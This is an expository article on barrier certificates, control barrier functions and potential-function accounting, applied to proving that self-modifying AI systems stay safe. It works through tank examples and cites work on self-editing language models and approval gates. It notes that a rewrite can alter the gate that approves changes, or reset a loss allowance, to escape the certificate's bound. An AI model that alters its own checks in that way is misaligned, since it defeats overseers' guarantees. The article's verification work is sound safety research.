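# Barrier certificates and potential functions for proving that a self-modifying system stays safe

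## Self-modification as a sequence of states

A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state of a process and proves that the process never enters an unsafe state. The process stays safe for as long as it runs if the numbers for all starting states are on one side of a critical value, the numbers for all unsafe states are on the other, and no step can take the process across. Control engineers developed the method in the early 2000s. Mathematicians and computer scientists use similar functions called potential functions.

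The method suits any system that moves from state to state by definite rules, including a computer program that rewrites itself. Some AI systems now edit their own parameters and code. Anyone relying on such a system would want an assurance that covers every future rewrite, not only the next one. Self-modifying systems are unusual in that a step can change the rule for taking steps.

### A program that changes its own rule

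A simple example is a program that fills a ten-litre tank. It uses x, the litres already in the tank, and a, the litres it will add next. Its update rule is the instruction "add a to x". After each addition, the program rewrites that instruction, replacing a with a new constant between zero and half the old one. Starting from an empty tank with a = 4, the pair (x, a) might go through the values (0, 4), (4, 2), (6, 1), (7, 0.5) and so on.

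Each pair is a *state*, which is everything the model tracks at one moment about the system and the world it acts on, including the system's current code. Here the water is part of the world and the constant is part of the program, so two tanks that hold six litres each are in different states if one program is about to add one litre and the other five. A *transition* is a step from one state to the next. Most states in this example have many possible successors, because the program has some freedom in choosing its new constant. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states, each reached from the previous one by a transition. The *initial states* are those in which the process may begin, here an empty tank with the constant a anywhere from 0 to 4. The *unsafe set* contains the states that must never occur, here all those with x above 10.

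A self-modifying program has a fixed law of motion if its code is treated as part of the state. The program replaces its own instructions, but the machine that executes them does not change, so the law that leads from one state to the next stays the same. Including the code makes the state space much larger, because it has to contain every program that the system might become.

Control theory has long used states of this mixed kind. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), Prajna and Jadbabaie studied systems whose state consists of a mode of operation and a set of continuous quantities. The mode determines which equations govern the quantities, and the system sometimes jumps from one mode to another. In a self-modifying system, the update rule can take the place of the mode. The match is imperfect because Prajna and Jadbabaie assume a finite list of modes,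 known in advance, and a program that writes new code may create update rules that are not on any such list.

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a learning agent's state in five parts: its update rules, the family of predictors it can represent, its architecture, the computing substrate it runs on, and the component that selects and approves changes. One step is written as s<sub>t+1</sub> = Φ(s<sub>t</sub>, E<sub>t</sub>), where s<sub>t</sub> is the state at time t and E<sub>t</sub> is the evidence the agent has at that time. The paper is about whether a self-modifying agent can still learn, not whether it stays safe, but the same description of state can be used to study safety. Because the state includes the component that approves changes, a change can alter that component too.

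### Safety and stability

A system is safe if no trajectory from any initial state ever reaches the unsafe set. The definition in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) covers every initial state, every sequence of outside inputs and every time step from zero onwards. A system that avoids the unsafe set on nearly all its trajectories does not meet this definition.

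Stability differs from safety: a stable system settles near a chosen state and returns there after a small push. A tank controller can be stable but unsafe if it overshoots to twelve litres, flooding the floor, before draining back to six. A controller that keeps the level swinging between two and six litres forever is safe, even though it never settles. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) relate this difference to an older distinction in computer science, between properties that guarantee bad things never happen and properties that guarantee good things eventually happen. They observe that control theory had given far more attention to the second kind.

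The classical tool for proving stability is Aleksandr Lyapunov's *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory, much as friction drains a pendulum's energy until it hangs still. A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles, whereas a barrier certificate proves that it stays out of the unsafe set, without determining where in the safe region it goes. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a move "from convergence to invariance".

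The two methods overlap. A Lyapunov function never rises as the system runs, so the states at which it is below a given value form a set that the system cannot leave. If that set contains the initial states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe. Ames and colleagues accept this argument but consider it needlessly restrictive, because it confines the system at every level of the function and not only at the level that matters for safety. Even a system far from any unsafe state could never move slightly away from its target, which would be a severe restriction for a program that is supposed to go on changing. Conversely, *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) proves that, under mild technical assumptions, every robustly safe system has a barrier function in the form of a Lyapunov function, though one that proves settling towards a set of states rather than a single point.

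### Why runs are not enough, and what induction adds

Suppose the tank program instead replaces its constant a with a/(1 + a). Starting from an empty tank and a = 1, it adds one litre, then a half, a third, a quarter, and so on. After ten thousand steps the tank holds about 9.79 litres and the next addition is about a ten-thousandth of a litre. The tank still overflows at step 12,367, though an engineer watching the gauge would very likely have concluded that the level had settled. A twenty-litre tank would overflow at step 272,400,600.

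*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and shows that a run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point. Observing a finite part of one run can therefore refute a claim of safety, but no number of finite tests can prove it, because a violation may occur just after each test stopped.

Testing every case can be impractical even when the number of cases is finite. In the essay *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered the circuit that multiplied 27-bit numbers in a machine at his university. Trying each of the 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications once, at 2<sup>14</sup> a second, would have taken some 30,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none, and that confidence has to come from reasoning about how the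 mechanism works inside.

Induction can answer questions about all future steps. Leslie Lamport's *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance* (2018) describes the method. If a condition holds in every initial state, and every step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds, then it holds in every state the system can reach. If the condition also rules out the unsafe states, the system is safe. The states that satisfy such a condition form an *invariant set*, which the system cannot leave once inside.

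The obvious condition often fails. For the original tank program, which at least halves its constant at each step, the condition "the tank holds at most ten litres" fails because it leaves out a, the amount the next step will add. The state (9, 4) satisfies it, but the next state, with thirteen litres, does not. The condition x + 2a ≤ 8 works. A step adds a to x and leaves a new constant of at most a/2, so the new value of x + 2a is at most (x + a) + a, which is the old value. The sum is at most 8 in every initial state and never increases. Since a is never negative, the tank never holds more than eight litres, whatever constants the program picks and however long it runs.

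The same check rejects the program that overflowed. The state (7, 0.5) satisfies x + 2a ≤ 8, but one step under the altered rule leads to 7.5 litres and a constant of one third, which brings x + 2a to about 8.17. That program, started with a = 1, never visits (7, 0.5), but an inductive check has to cover every state that meets the condition, including those that no run reaches. A failure at an unreachable state shows only that the condition was badly chosen. In this example no other condition would work either, because the tank does overflow. In general, finding the right condition is the hard part. Lamport went back to three specifications he had written years earlier, and in all three a randomised search found counterexamples to conditions he had believed to be inductive.

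### One number per state

It helps to use the quantity x + 2a, from the condition x + 2a ≤ 8, to define a *potential*. A potential, written V, is a function that gives each state one number, with higher numbers always meaning safer states. For the tank, we can use V = 10 − x − 2a. This is the room that would be left if the program kept adding as much as its rule allows, since a + a/2 + a/4 + … = 2a.

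The *critical level*, V<sub>crit</sub>, is a value that lies above the potential of every unsafe state. Here it is 0, because V is negative whenever the tank holds more than ten litres. The *margin* is the potential of the current state minus the critical level. The *decrement* of a step is the amount by which the step lowers the potential, or zero if it doesn't lower it. For example, the state (0, 4) has potential 2 and margin 2. If a fault makes the program rewrite 4 as 2.25 instead of 2, the next state (4, 2.25) has potential 1.5, so the decrement is 0.5 and the remaining margin is 1.5.

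The sign is usually reversed in the control literature. In Prajna and Jadbabaie's form, the barrier certificate is B = V<sub>crit</sub> − V, which is at most 0 at the start and above 0 in every unsafe state, so lower values are safer. For the tank, B = x + 2a − 10, which starts at −2 when a = 4. Lyapunov functions also conventionally fall as the system's condition improves. Ames and colleagues, however, describe the safe set by a function h that is at least 0 on it, which matches V in direction, and they set B = −h.

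### What present systems modify

Most of the self-modifying systems that researchers built in 2025 and 2026 are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model consists of *weights*, billions of numbers set during training. An *adapter* is a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts the effect of the weights, and engineers can keep it separate or merge it into them. The *scaffold*, sometimes called the harness, is the ordinary software around the model: its prompts, tools, tests, and method of dividing up a task.

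Many self-modifying systems leave their weights unchanged. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) lists several that rewrite their own prompts and others, including the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), that also edit the agent's code. The procedure for making changes can itself be open to change, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses under the name "hyperagents". In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) point out that an auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will miss a rewritten scaffold. They suspect that such rewrites can expand what a frozen model can do, and have proposed but not run an experiment to test this. Whatever the result, a state that records the weights but not the scaffold is incomplete.

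Other systems do change the model. *SIA* (2026) describes one that updates the model's weights and its scaffold. In SEAL, an earlier system, the model writes its own training data and settings. A conventional training step then uses them to produce an adapter, which the system discards after each episode.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the clearest example of a trajectory. A model with 27 billion weights examines its own right and wrong answers to mathematics problems and writes a program that constructs a small change to its weights. Eight sessions each propose one such edit. A *gate*, a check that accepts or rejects each proposed modification before it takes effect, scores every candidate on 500 problems hidden from the model. The system merges the best edit if it scores higher than the current model, and the edited model then writes the next one. Over five generations,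 the score on the gate's problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with no improvement in the fifth. On 500 other problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

The gate's score somewhat resembles a potential function. The gate accepts only edits that raise the score, so it never fell from one generation to the next. But the score measures skill at mathematics, and Zhang and Li do not specify an unsafe set that it should keep the model out of. Instead, as precautions, they run the editing programs without network access, limit the size of each edit, and allow a human to inspect or reverse any edit.

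*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong in one step. A 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. A 27-billion-weight model of the same family, with the same task and tools, found an edit that raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on problems it had never seen. Each session began again from the original weights, so these edits are separate single steps, whereas in a chain the broken model would have made the next edit.

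People can examine every model across five generations. They can't do that for an endless series, or for the billion modifications that some theorists of self-improving agents have in mind, so an argument about one step would have to cover all the others. A simple formula was enough for the tank. When is one number per state enough to certify an unlimited series of rewrites by a system that can change its code, its weights and the check that approves its changes?

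## The basic certificate: a potential, a critical level and a one-step check

Assigning one number to each state is enough to prove a system safe if the numbers satisfy three conditions, which Prajna and Jadbabaie set out in 2004. They began with a continuous system, whose state changes without jumps under one fixed law of motion, and extended their certificates to systems that switch between laws. With one important change, the method also works for programs, which move in discrete steps.

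A leaking tank is a simple example. A pump adds one litre a minute, and a hole in the bottom drains a fifth of the contents per minute, so the level x changes at the rate dx/dt = 1 − 0.2x. Inflow and outflow balance at five litres. The tank starts with between zero and four litres, and any level above eight litres is unsafe.

### The three conditions and their proof

Prajna and Jadbabaie write the law of motion as dx/dt = f(x, d). Here x is the state, usually a list of several quantities, and d is a disturbance that can vary in any way, and as fast as it likes, within known limits. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B such that:

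1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
3. (∂B/∂x) f(x, d) ≤ 0 for every state with B(x) = 0 and every possible disturbance.

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. One can compute it by multiplying the rate of change of each quantity in the state by the sensitivity of B to that quantity and adding the products, without solving the equations of motion or working out which states the system can reach. In terms of the potential V, the conditions mean that V starts at or above the critical level, is below it in every unsafe state, and is not falling wherever it equals that level.

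For the leaking tank, B = x − 6 works. It is at most −2 in the initial states and above 2 in the unsafe ones. B is zero only at six litres, where the level changes at 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 litres a minute, so B is falling there. B still works if the pump's delivery varies between zero and 1.1 litres a minute, because the level's rate of change at six litres is then at most −0.1 litres a minute.

The proof follows a single trajectory. B starts at or below zero and is positive in every unsafe state. Since B changes continuously, it would have to pass through zero before the system could become unsafe. By the third condition, B is not rising when it equals zero, from which Prajna and Jadbabaie conclude that it can never become positive. Because the trajectory and its duration were arbitrary, this holds for every run of the system.

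### A gap at the boundary

The last inference in that proof does not always hold. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, gives a counterexample in which a point moves right along a line at constant speed 1. It starts at −1 or further left, and the unsafe states are 1 and everything to the right of it. Let B = x³, which is at most −1 at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe states. Because the speed is 1, B changes at the rate 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only place where B is zero. All three conditions hold, yet a point that starts at −1 reaches 1 after two time units.

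The function x³ is flat at zero, so B's rate of change is zero at the instant the point crosses. This does not stop the point from crossing, and B continues to rise afterward.

The simplest repair is to replace "≤ 0" in the third condition with "< 0", so that B must be falling wherever it equals zero. The proof then holds, because if a trajectory reached an unsafe state, there would be a last moment before then at which B was zero. B would be positive just after that moment, so it could not have been falling at that moment, which contradicts the strict condition. The function x³ correctly fails the strict condition, since the system is unsafe.

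Prajna also gives a repair that keeps "≤". It requires B to have a non-zero slope wherever B equals zero, which rules out x³, and it requires the system's speed to vary gently from state to state (local Lipschitz continuity). A second counterexample shows why the speed condition is needed. If dx/dt is the cube root of x, a system that starts at zero can stay there forever, but x = (2t/3)<sup>3/2</sup> also starts at zero and satisfies the same equation, and it reaches 1 at t = 1.5. The function B = x has slope 1 everywhere and a rate of change of zero at the boundary, yet the system can still reach the unsafe states, x ≥ 1.

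Later papers often take the strict form as their definition. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, and Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, both use it to certify neural networks that steer a simulated car along a path. Some of the networks in the first paper had a thousand neurons. The size of the network affected how much work it took to check the three conditions, but the conditions stayed the same.

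### Checking the boundary or checking everywhere

Prajna and Jadbabaie also offer a more demanding version, in which B must not rise at any state, not just where B is zero. B then never rises along a trajectory, so its value at any later time is at most its initial value, which is at most zero, and the state cannot be unsafe. The proof does not involve a moment of crossing, so "≤" is enough. This version excludes x³ because that function rises everywhere except at zero.

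The no-rise version also excludes B = x − 6 for the leaking tank, because B rises with the water level, which climbs by a litre a minute when the tank is empty. An empty tank is eight litres short of the unsafe region, but the no-rise condition, like Lyapunov's, applies everywhere.

The function B = x²(2x − 15) is a no-rise certificate for this tank. It is zero for an empty tank, negative up to 7.5 litres and positive above that. Its rate of change is −1.2x(x − 5)², which is never positive because x is never negative. No linear or quadratic function works. Levels below five litres rise and levels above five fall, so a function that never rises over time must have its lowest value at five. A quadratic with its lowest value at five is symmetrical about that point, so it is larger at zero litres, an initial state, than just above eight, but a certificate must be larger just above eight.

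Certificates are easier to compute under the no-rise version, because any weighted average of two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it. The certificates therefore form a convex set, which computers can search efficiently. An average of two functions that pass the boundary check can fail it, because the average has a different boundary, which may include states that neither function's check covered.

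An example in Prajna's thesis shows how much the choice can matter. A controller switches on and off to keep one quantity from exceeding 5 in absolute value while a disturbance pushes on the system. The first search, which in effect required that the barrier function never rise during continuous motion, proved safety only for disturbances up to 0.005. Two more rounds using the boundary form raised that limit to 0.625 and then to 1.

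Still, the strict boundary check can fail where the no-rise version succeeds. If the hole in the tank is closed and the pump is off, the level never changes. The system is safe, and B = x − 6 satisfies the no-rise version because B stays constant. But no function satisfies the strict boundary check. B has to be at most zero at four litres and positive above eight, so it equals zero at some level in between, and its rate of change there is zero, while the check requires a negative rate.

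There are useful conditions between these two. Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, start from the principle that a certificate is any function that is at most zero on every reachable state and positive on every unsafe one. In general nobody can check that directly, so they look for conditions on rates that imply it. Theirs sets a limit on how fast B may rise, and the limit depends on the current value of B. In the simplest case, which they attribute to earlier work by Kong and colleagues, the limit is proportional to B:

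dB/dt ≤ αB, where α is a constant.

For the leaking tank and B = x − 6, the rate is −0.2B − 0.2, so the condition holds with α = −0.2. When the tank is empty, B is −6 and may rise by up to 1.2 a minute, but it rises by only 1. The permitted rate shrinks as B approaches zero, and at zero B cannot rise. A quantity that started at the same value as B and rose at exactly the permitted rate would approach zero without reaching it. B never exceeds that quantity, so it also stays below zero. If α is fixed in advance, an average of certificates is also a certificate, so the efficient search still works.

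*Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (Wang, Han and Egerstedt, 2018) compared this kind of relaxed condition with the no-rise version on a system with two variables. The initial and unsafe sets were discs of radius 0.5, centred at (1.5, −1) and (−1.4, −1.6). Both conditions yielded a certificate, but the relaxed one certified a far larger region as safe.

### Steps that jump over the boundary

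A program that rewrites itself changes in discrete steps, and a single step can take B from a negative value to a positive one without passing through zero.

Suppose a program adds four litres to a tank whenever the level is below six, and removes one litre otherwise. At exactly six litres the next level is five, so checking B = x − 6 only at the boundary finds no problem. But a tank that starts with one litre goes to five, well inside the safe side, and then to nine, above the unsafe level of eight.

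For discrete steps the third condition must therefore cover the whole safe side:

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B ≤ 0 at every state that can follow x.

This is the inductive argument from the previous section, with "B is at most zero" as the condition that every step preserves. Prajna and Jadbabaie require this kind of check for the jumps of switching systems. The check is harder than its continuous counterpart because it must hold throughout a region of states, not just on the region's edge. For a self-modifying program, that region includes every version of the code that the certificate classifies as safe.

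A discrete version of the leaking tank shows that B may still rise. Once a minute, a program removes a fifth of the water and adds one litre:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = 0.8x<sub>t</sub> + 1.

As before, the tank starts with at most four litres and is unsafe above eight. With B = x − 6, the safe side is every level up to six. From any such level, the next one is at most 0.8 × 6 + 1 = 5.8, so the program never leaves this set. If the tank starts empty, its level goes through 0, 1, 1.8, 2.44 and so on towards five, while B goes through −6, −5, −4.2, −3.56 and so on towards −1. The system stays safe forever even though B rises at every step.

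Any critical level from five to eight litres would work equally well, but 4.5 litres would not, because a tank holding 4.5 litres goes to 4.6 at the next step. That step is harmless, but it leaves the set, so the set is not invariant and the induction fails.

### Choosing actions that preserve the margin

The margin in this example is 6 − x. One step changes it to 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2, so no step can shrink it by more than a fifth. Control engineers use this kind of bound as a rule for systems that can choose between actions.

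A *control barrier function* is a function h, at least zero exactly on the states that count as safe, for which every safe state has at least one available action that keeps h from falling too fast. The idea arose for continuous systems, and Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended it to discrete ones. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) has the usual discrete form:

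h(x<sub>t+1</sub>) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x<sub>t</sub>), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Since h is the margin, each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the margin that remains. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves safety in one line by applying the inequality t times. The margin after t steps is at least (1 − γ)<sup>t</sup> times the initial margin, which is never negative. With γ = 0.2 and an initial margin of 6, at least 0.64 remains after ten steps. The guaranteed minimum shrinks with each step but never reaches zero.

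The fraction γ sets how much of its remaining margin the system may lose in one step. With γ = 1, a step may use up the whole margin, and the rule reduces to checking that a safe state leads to a safe state. With a smaller γ, the system has to slow down as it gets closer to the boundary. The fraction need not be constant. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020), which builds the rule into a controller that plans ahead, also considers making the permitted loss an increasing function of the margin that never exceeds the margin itself.

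Now let the program choose how many litres, u, to add after it has removed a fifth of the water. With h = 6 − x, the inequality becomes u ≤ 6γ + (0.2 − γ)x. The largest addition it permits depends on the level and on γ:

| Level before the step (litres) | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At six litres the margin is zero, and all three rules allow the program to replace only the 1.2 litres it has just removed. Far from the boundary, the rules differ by a factor of up to five.

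In practice the rule often works as a filter. One part of the system proposes an action without checking whether it is safe. If the action satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on; otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest action that does. If the program proposes adding three litres to a tank that holds four, the filter with γ = 0.5 cuts this to 1.8. A gate on self-modifications could apply the same test to a proposed rewrite.

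The filter cannot help in a state where every available action fails the check. Suppose the pump cannot add less than 1.5 litres at a time. At six litres the next level is at least 6.3, so h = 6 − x is not a control barrier function for this pump. The function h = 8 − x is one, because even a tank holding eight litres drops to 7.9 if the pump adds its minimum. A designer has to show in advance that every safe state has an action that passes the check. Otherwise a series of approved steps may lead to a state from which no approved step exists.

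The rule decides in advance that safety takes priority over usefulness when the two conflict. Wang and colleagues describe a common arrangement for continuous systems, in which a second function, called a Lyapunov function, measures progress towards a goal. At each moment an optimiser picks the action that takes the least effort while satisfying both the progress condition and the safety condition. It may relax the progress condition at a penalty, but never the safety condition. For many continuous systems the safety condition is linear in the action, so the optimisation is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Agrawal and Sreenath found that in discrete time the optimisation generally becomes a harder, nonlinear problem, because a whole step can change h in a complicated way.

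The discrete rule also does not cover what happens between steps. If a program acts once a minute on a tank that fills continuously, the level may exceed the limit and fall back below it before the next reading. To prevent this, *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) bounds how much the continuous condition can change between two decisions and requires each decision to satisfy the condition by at least that margin.

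### Does every safe system have a certificate?

A certificate proves that a system is safe, but the converse, that every safe system has a certificate, needs its own proof. Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, proved such a converse for the no-rise version and explained the idea with a four-state system.

State 1 is the initial state and state 4 is unsafe. The possible steps are from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. A certificate assigns a number to each state, B<sub>1</sub> to B<sub>4</sub>, so that no step raises the number and the unsafe state has a higher number than the initial one. Finding such numbers is a linear program, which means choosing values that make a linear expression as large as possible under linear constraints:

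maximise B<sub>4</sub> − B<sub>1</sub>, subject to B<sub>2</sub> ≤ B<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>3</sub> ≤ B<sub>2</sub> and B<sub>4</sub> ≤ B<sub>2</sub>.

The constraints imply B<sub>4</sub> ≤ B<sub>2</sub> ≤ B<sub>1</sub>, so the maximum is zero and there is no certificate. This is correct, since the system can go from 1 to 2 to 4.

Every linear program has a companion problem called its dual. Here the dual is to send one unit of some substance from state 1 to state 4 along the permitted steps, with as much leaving each state in between as enters it. The only solution sends the whole unit from 1 to 2 and then to 4, which is the unsafe path.

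If the last step instead leads from 4 to 2, the constraint B<sub>4</sub> ≤ B<sub>2</sub> becomes B<sub>2</sub> ≤ B<sub>4</sub>. B<sub>4</sub> then has no upper bound, so the maximum is infinite. The numbers 0, 0, 0 and 1 are one certificate among many. The transport problem has no solution, because no step leads into state 4.

These are the only two possibilities for any finite system. If there is no certificate, the maximum is zero, and by the theory of linear programming the transport problem has a solution. That solution moves something from an initial state to an unsafe one, which requires a path between them, so the system is unsafe. A safe finite system therefore always has a certificate.

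For continuous systems, Prajna and Rantzer replace the transported substance with a density over the state space. The argument then also requires the law of motion to be smooth, and the initial set, the unsafe set and the region under study to be closed and bounded. In addition, some function must strictly decrease along the flow at every state in the region. This last assumption excludes any region that contains a resting point, because the state doesn't change there and so no function of it can decrease. It also excludes any region that contains a cycle, because a function that decreased all the way round could not return to its starting value.

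The leaking tank has a certificate, but the theorem does not apply to it directly because it has a resting point at five litres. Prajna and Rantzer suggest cutting a small neighbourhood of the resting point out of the region and requiring that B not rise in what remains. This is valid if the neighbourhood contains no initial or unsafe states and the flow either never leaves it or never enters it. For the tank, the levels between 4.5 and 5.5 litres would qualify. The theorem's assumption holds whenever every trajectory leaves the region and its immediate surroundings within some fixed time.

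Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, removed the need for an everywhere-falling function by assuming a stronger kind of safety. A system is *robustly safe* if it remains safe when any error below some small limit disturbs its speed at every moment. Ratschan proved that every robustly safe system has a certificate of the strict boundary kind, provided that the safe states form a bounded set and the initial and unsafe sets do not touch. The leaking tank is robustly safe, since with an error of half a litre a minute its level would settle at 7.5 litres at most. The closed tank is not, because the slightest steady inflow would eventually fill it, and it has no strict certificate. It is therefore a counterexample to the statement by Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, that strict certificates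 are known to exist for any safe system.

A model of a real system is never exact, so it is reasonable to require robust safety, meaning safety with some margin. The converse theorems are encouraging because they show that a certificate exists for any self-modifying system that is robustly safe and meets the theorems' other assumptions.

But the theorems give no practical method for finding a certificate. Prajna and Rantzer assume that no certificate exists and derive an unsafe trajectory, so their proof never constructs B. Ratschan constructs a certificate from the set of all states that the slightly disturbed system can reach, but certificates were meant to avoid computing that set. Another theorem in the same paper shows that the states reachable within some finite time are enough to build an invariant set. This helps in principle, but Ratschan leaves open how to compute certificates.

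The theorems also don't guarantee that the function is simple. The linear program for a finite system has one unknown for every state. Software with 100 bits of memory has more than 10<sup>30</sup> states, so no engineer or computer could list the values, let alone check them. The most recent result is more specific about the function's form. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) considers systems subject to random noise over a limited period. It proves that a polynomial certificate exists when the chance of failure is strictly below the required threshold for every initial state, though the polynomial may have a high degree.

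Failing to find a polynomial certificate therefore does not prove that a system is unsafe, as Dai and colleagues point out. For the leaking tank, a search for a no-rise certificate would find none of degree one or two, and an engineer who stopped there would miss the cubic that proves the tank safe.

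## Allowing small losses: conditions on the sum of decrements

A system that keeps rewriting itself may lose a little potential at many steps, for example when a rewrite makes it faster but slightly less reliable. A certificate can still prove the system safe if its total losses over all steps never exceed the margin it started with.

### Adding up the decrements

Let V<sub>t</sub> be the potential after t steps, and let δ<sub>t</sub> be the decrement of step t. The potential after T steps is the initial potential plus every change since:

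V<sub>T</sub> = V<sub>0</sub> + (V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>0</sub>) + (V<sub>2</sub> − V<sub>1</sub>) + … + (V<sub>T</sub> − V<sub>T−1</sub>).

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because all the intermediate values cancel. No step lowers the potential by more than its decrement, so

V<sub>T</sub> ≥ V<sub>0</sub> − (δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub> + … + δ<sub>T</sub>).

If the decrements over all steps add up to at most V<sub>0</sub> − V<sub>crit</sub>, the initial margin, then V<sub>T</sub> is at least V<sub>crit</sub> for every T. Every unsafe state has a potential below V<sub>crit</sub>, so the system never enters one.

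Suppose a system starts with V = 10 and the critical level is 4, so its margin is 6. Decrements of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, each half the one before, add up to 6 in the limit, so V approaches 4 without ever reaching it. This is the worst case under the discrete barrier rule with γ = 0.5, which lets each step use up at most half of the remaining margin. The rule therefore keeps the total within the margin.

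Decrements of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit. (The tank that overflowed at step 12,367 followed the same series.) After 226 steps the potential is about 4.00004. Step 227 subtracts only 0.0044, but this takes the potential below the critical level. The system may still be safe, since some states below that level can be harmless, but the proof no longer covers it.

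A constant decrement of 0.01 is safe for exactly 600 steps, after which the potential is 4 and the next step crosses the threshold. This finite guarantee may be enough for a system that engineers re-examine every 500 steps, but it can't support a claim about all future rewrites.

A designer who wants a guarantee for an unlimited number of steps can choose how to spread the margin of 6 over them. If the allowance starts at 3 and halves at each step, the system may lose only about six millionths at step 20. The allowances 6/(t(t + 1)), which begin 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, also add up to 6, but the allowance at step 20 is still about 0.014. With these allowances, a margin of at least 6/(t + 1) remains after t steps.

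Adding the remaining allowance, R, to the state turns this into an inductive proof. R starts at 6, falls by at least the decrement at each step, and may not go below zero. Then V − R starts at 4 and never decreases, so V is always at least 4 + R. The potential that proved the first tank program safe, 10 − x − 2a, has the form V − R, with V = 10 − x and R = 2a. In a self-modifying program, R is also data that a rewrite might change, and a program that could reset R to 6 would have no limit on its losses.

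### Gross and net losses

The rule above uses *gross* accounting, which counts only losses. *Net* accounting also credits repairs that raise V. If V alternates forever between 10 and 8, the system loses 2 at every other step and its gross loss is infinite, so gross accounting rejects it although it is safe. The two methods give the same result when V never rises.

Under net accounting, the order of the steps matters. Suppose the potential starts at 10, must stay at or above 4, and undergoes two losses of 4 and two repairs of 4. If each loss is followed by a repair, the potential goes through 6, 10, 6 and 10. If both losses come first, it goes through 6, 2, 6 and 10. Both orders end at 10, but the second passes through a state outside the certified region, and that state may be unsafe. To prove safety with net accounting, one must therefore check that total losses minus total repairs are at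 most 6 after every step, not only at the end.

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) uses a certificate, introduced by Anand and colleagues in 2021, that requires losses to be recovered within a fixed number of steps. The function B may rise by at most ε in one step, but after any k consecutive steps it must be no higher than it was before them. It must also be at most zero at the start and exceed (k − 1)ε in every unsafe state. In the running example, let B be the amount by which the potential has fallen below 10, with ε = 2 and k = 4. The potential may go through 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the next step must bring it back to 10. B is above 6 in every unsafe state, and (k − 1)ε is (4 − 1) × 2 = 6, so the certificate holds.

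*SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for recursive self-improvement, assumes that a system's drift in one cycle is at most a constant times the absolute change in its quality. It adds up these absolute changes and concludes that if quality stays level on average, the bound on total drift grows only with the square root of the number of cycles. That rate applies to the net change in quality, not to the sum of absolute changes used in the bound. If quality goes up or down by one point each cycle with equal chance, the net change after 100 cycles is typically ten points or less, but the absolute changes add up to exactly 100. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of cycles and eventually exceeds any fixed margin.

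*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies net accounting to agents that rewrite their scaffold while the model stays fixed. The potential is the agent's average reward over its users' tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gate accepts a rewrite only if tests support a gain of at least some positive amount Δ. Between rewrites, the mix of tasks may change, which can lower the average by at most η, a measure of the difference between the old and new mixes. With high probability, the final reward is at least the initial reward plus the sum of the Δs for accepted rewrites minus the sum of the ηs. The proof gives the same bound at every step, as a safety argument would need. It also shows that a gate that accepts only improvements cannot prevent every loss, because users can change what they ask for.

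In the same framework, the total change along the path can exceed 1 even though the first and last agents differ by at most 1. For example, an agent might lose and regain the same skill many times, and comparing only the first and last agents would show no loss.

### The link to amortized analysis

Computer scientists use potential functions in a similar way to bound the total running time of a long series of operations when a few of them are very slow. For example, a program might keep a pile of items. Each operation removes any number of items from the top and then adds one, and moving each item takes one step. A single operation may take thousands of steps, so multiplying the worst case by the number of operations would greatly overstate the total.

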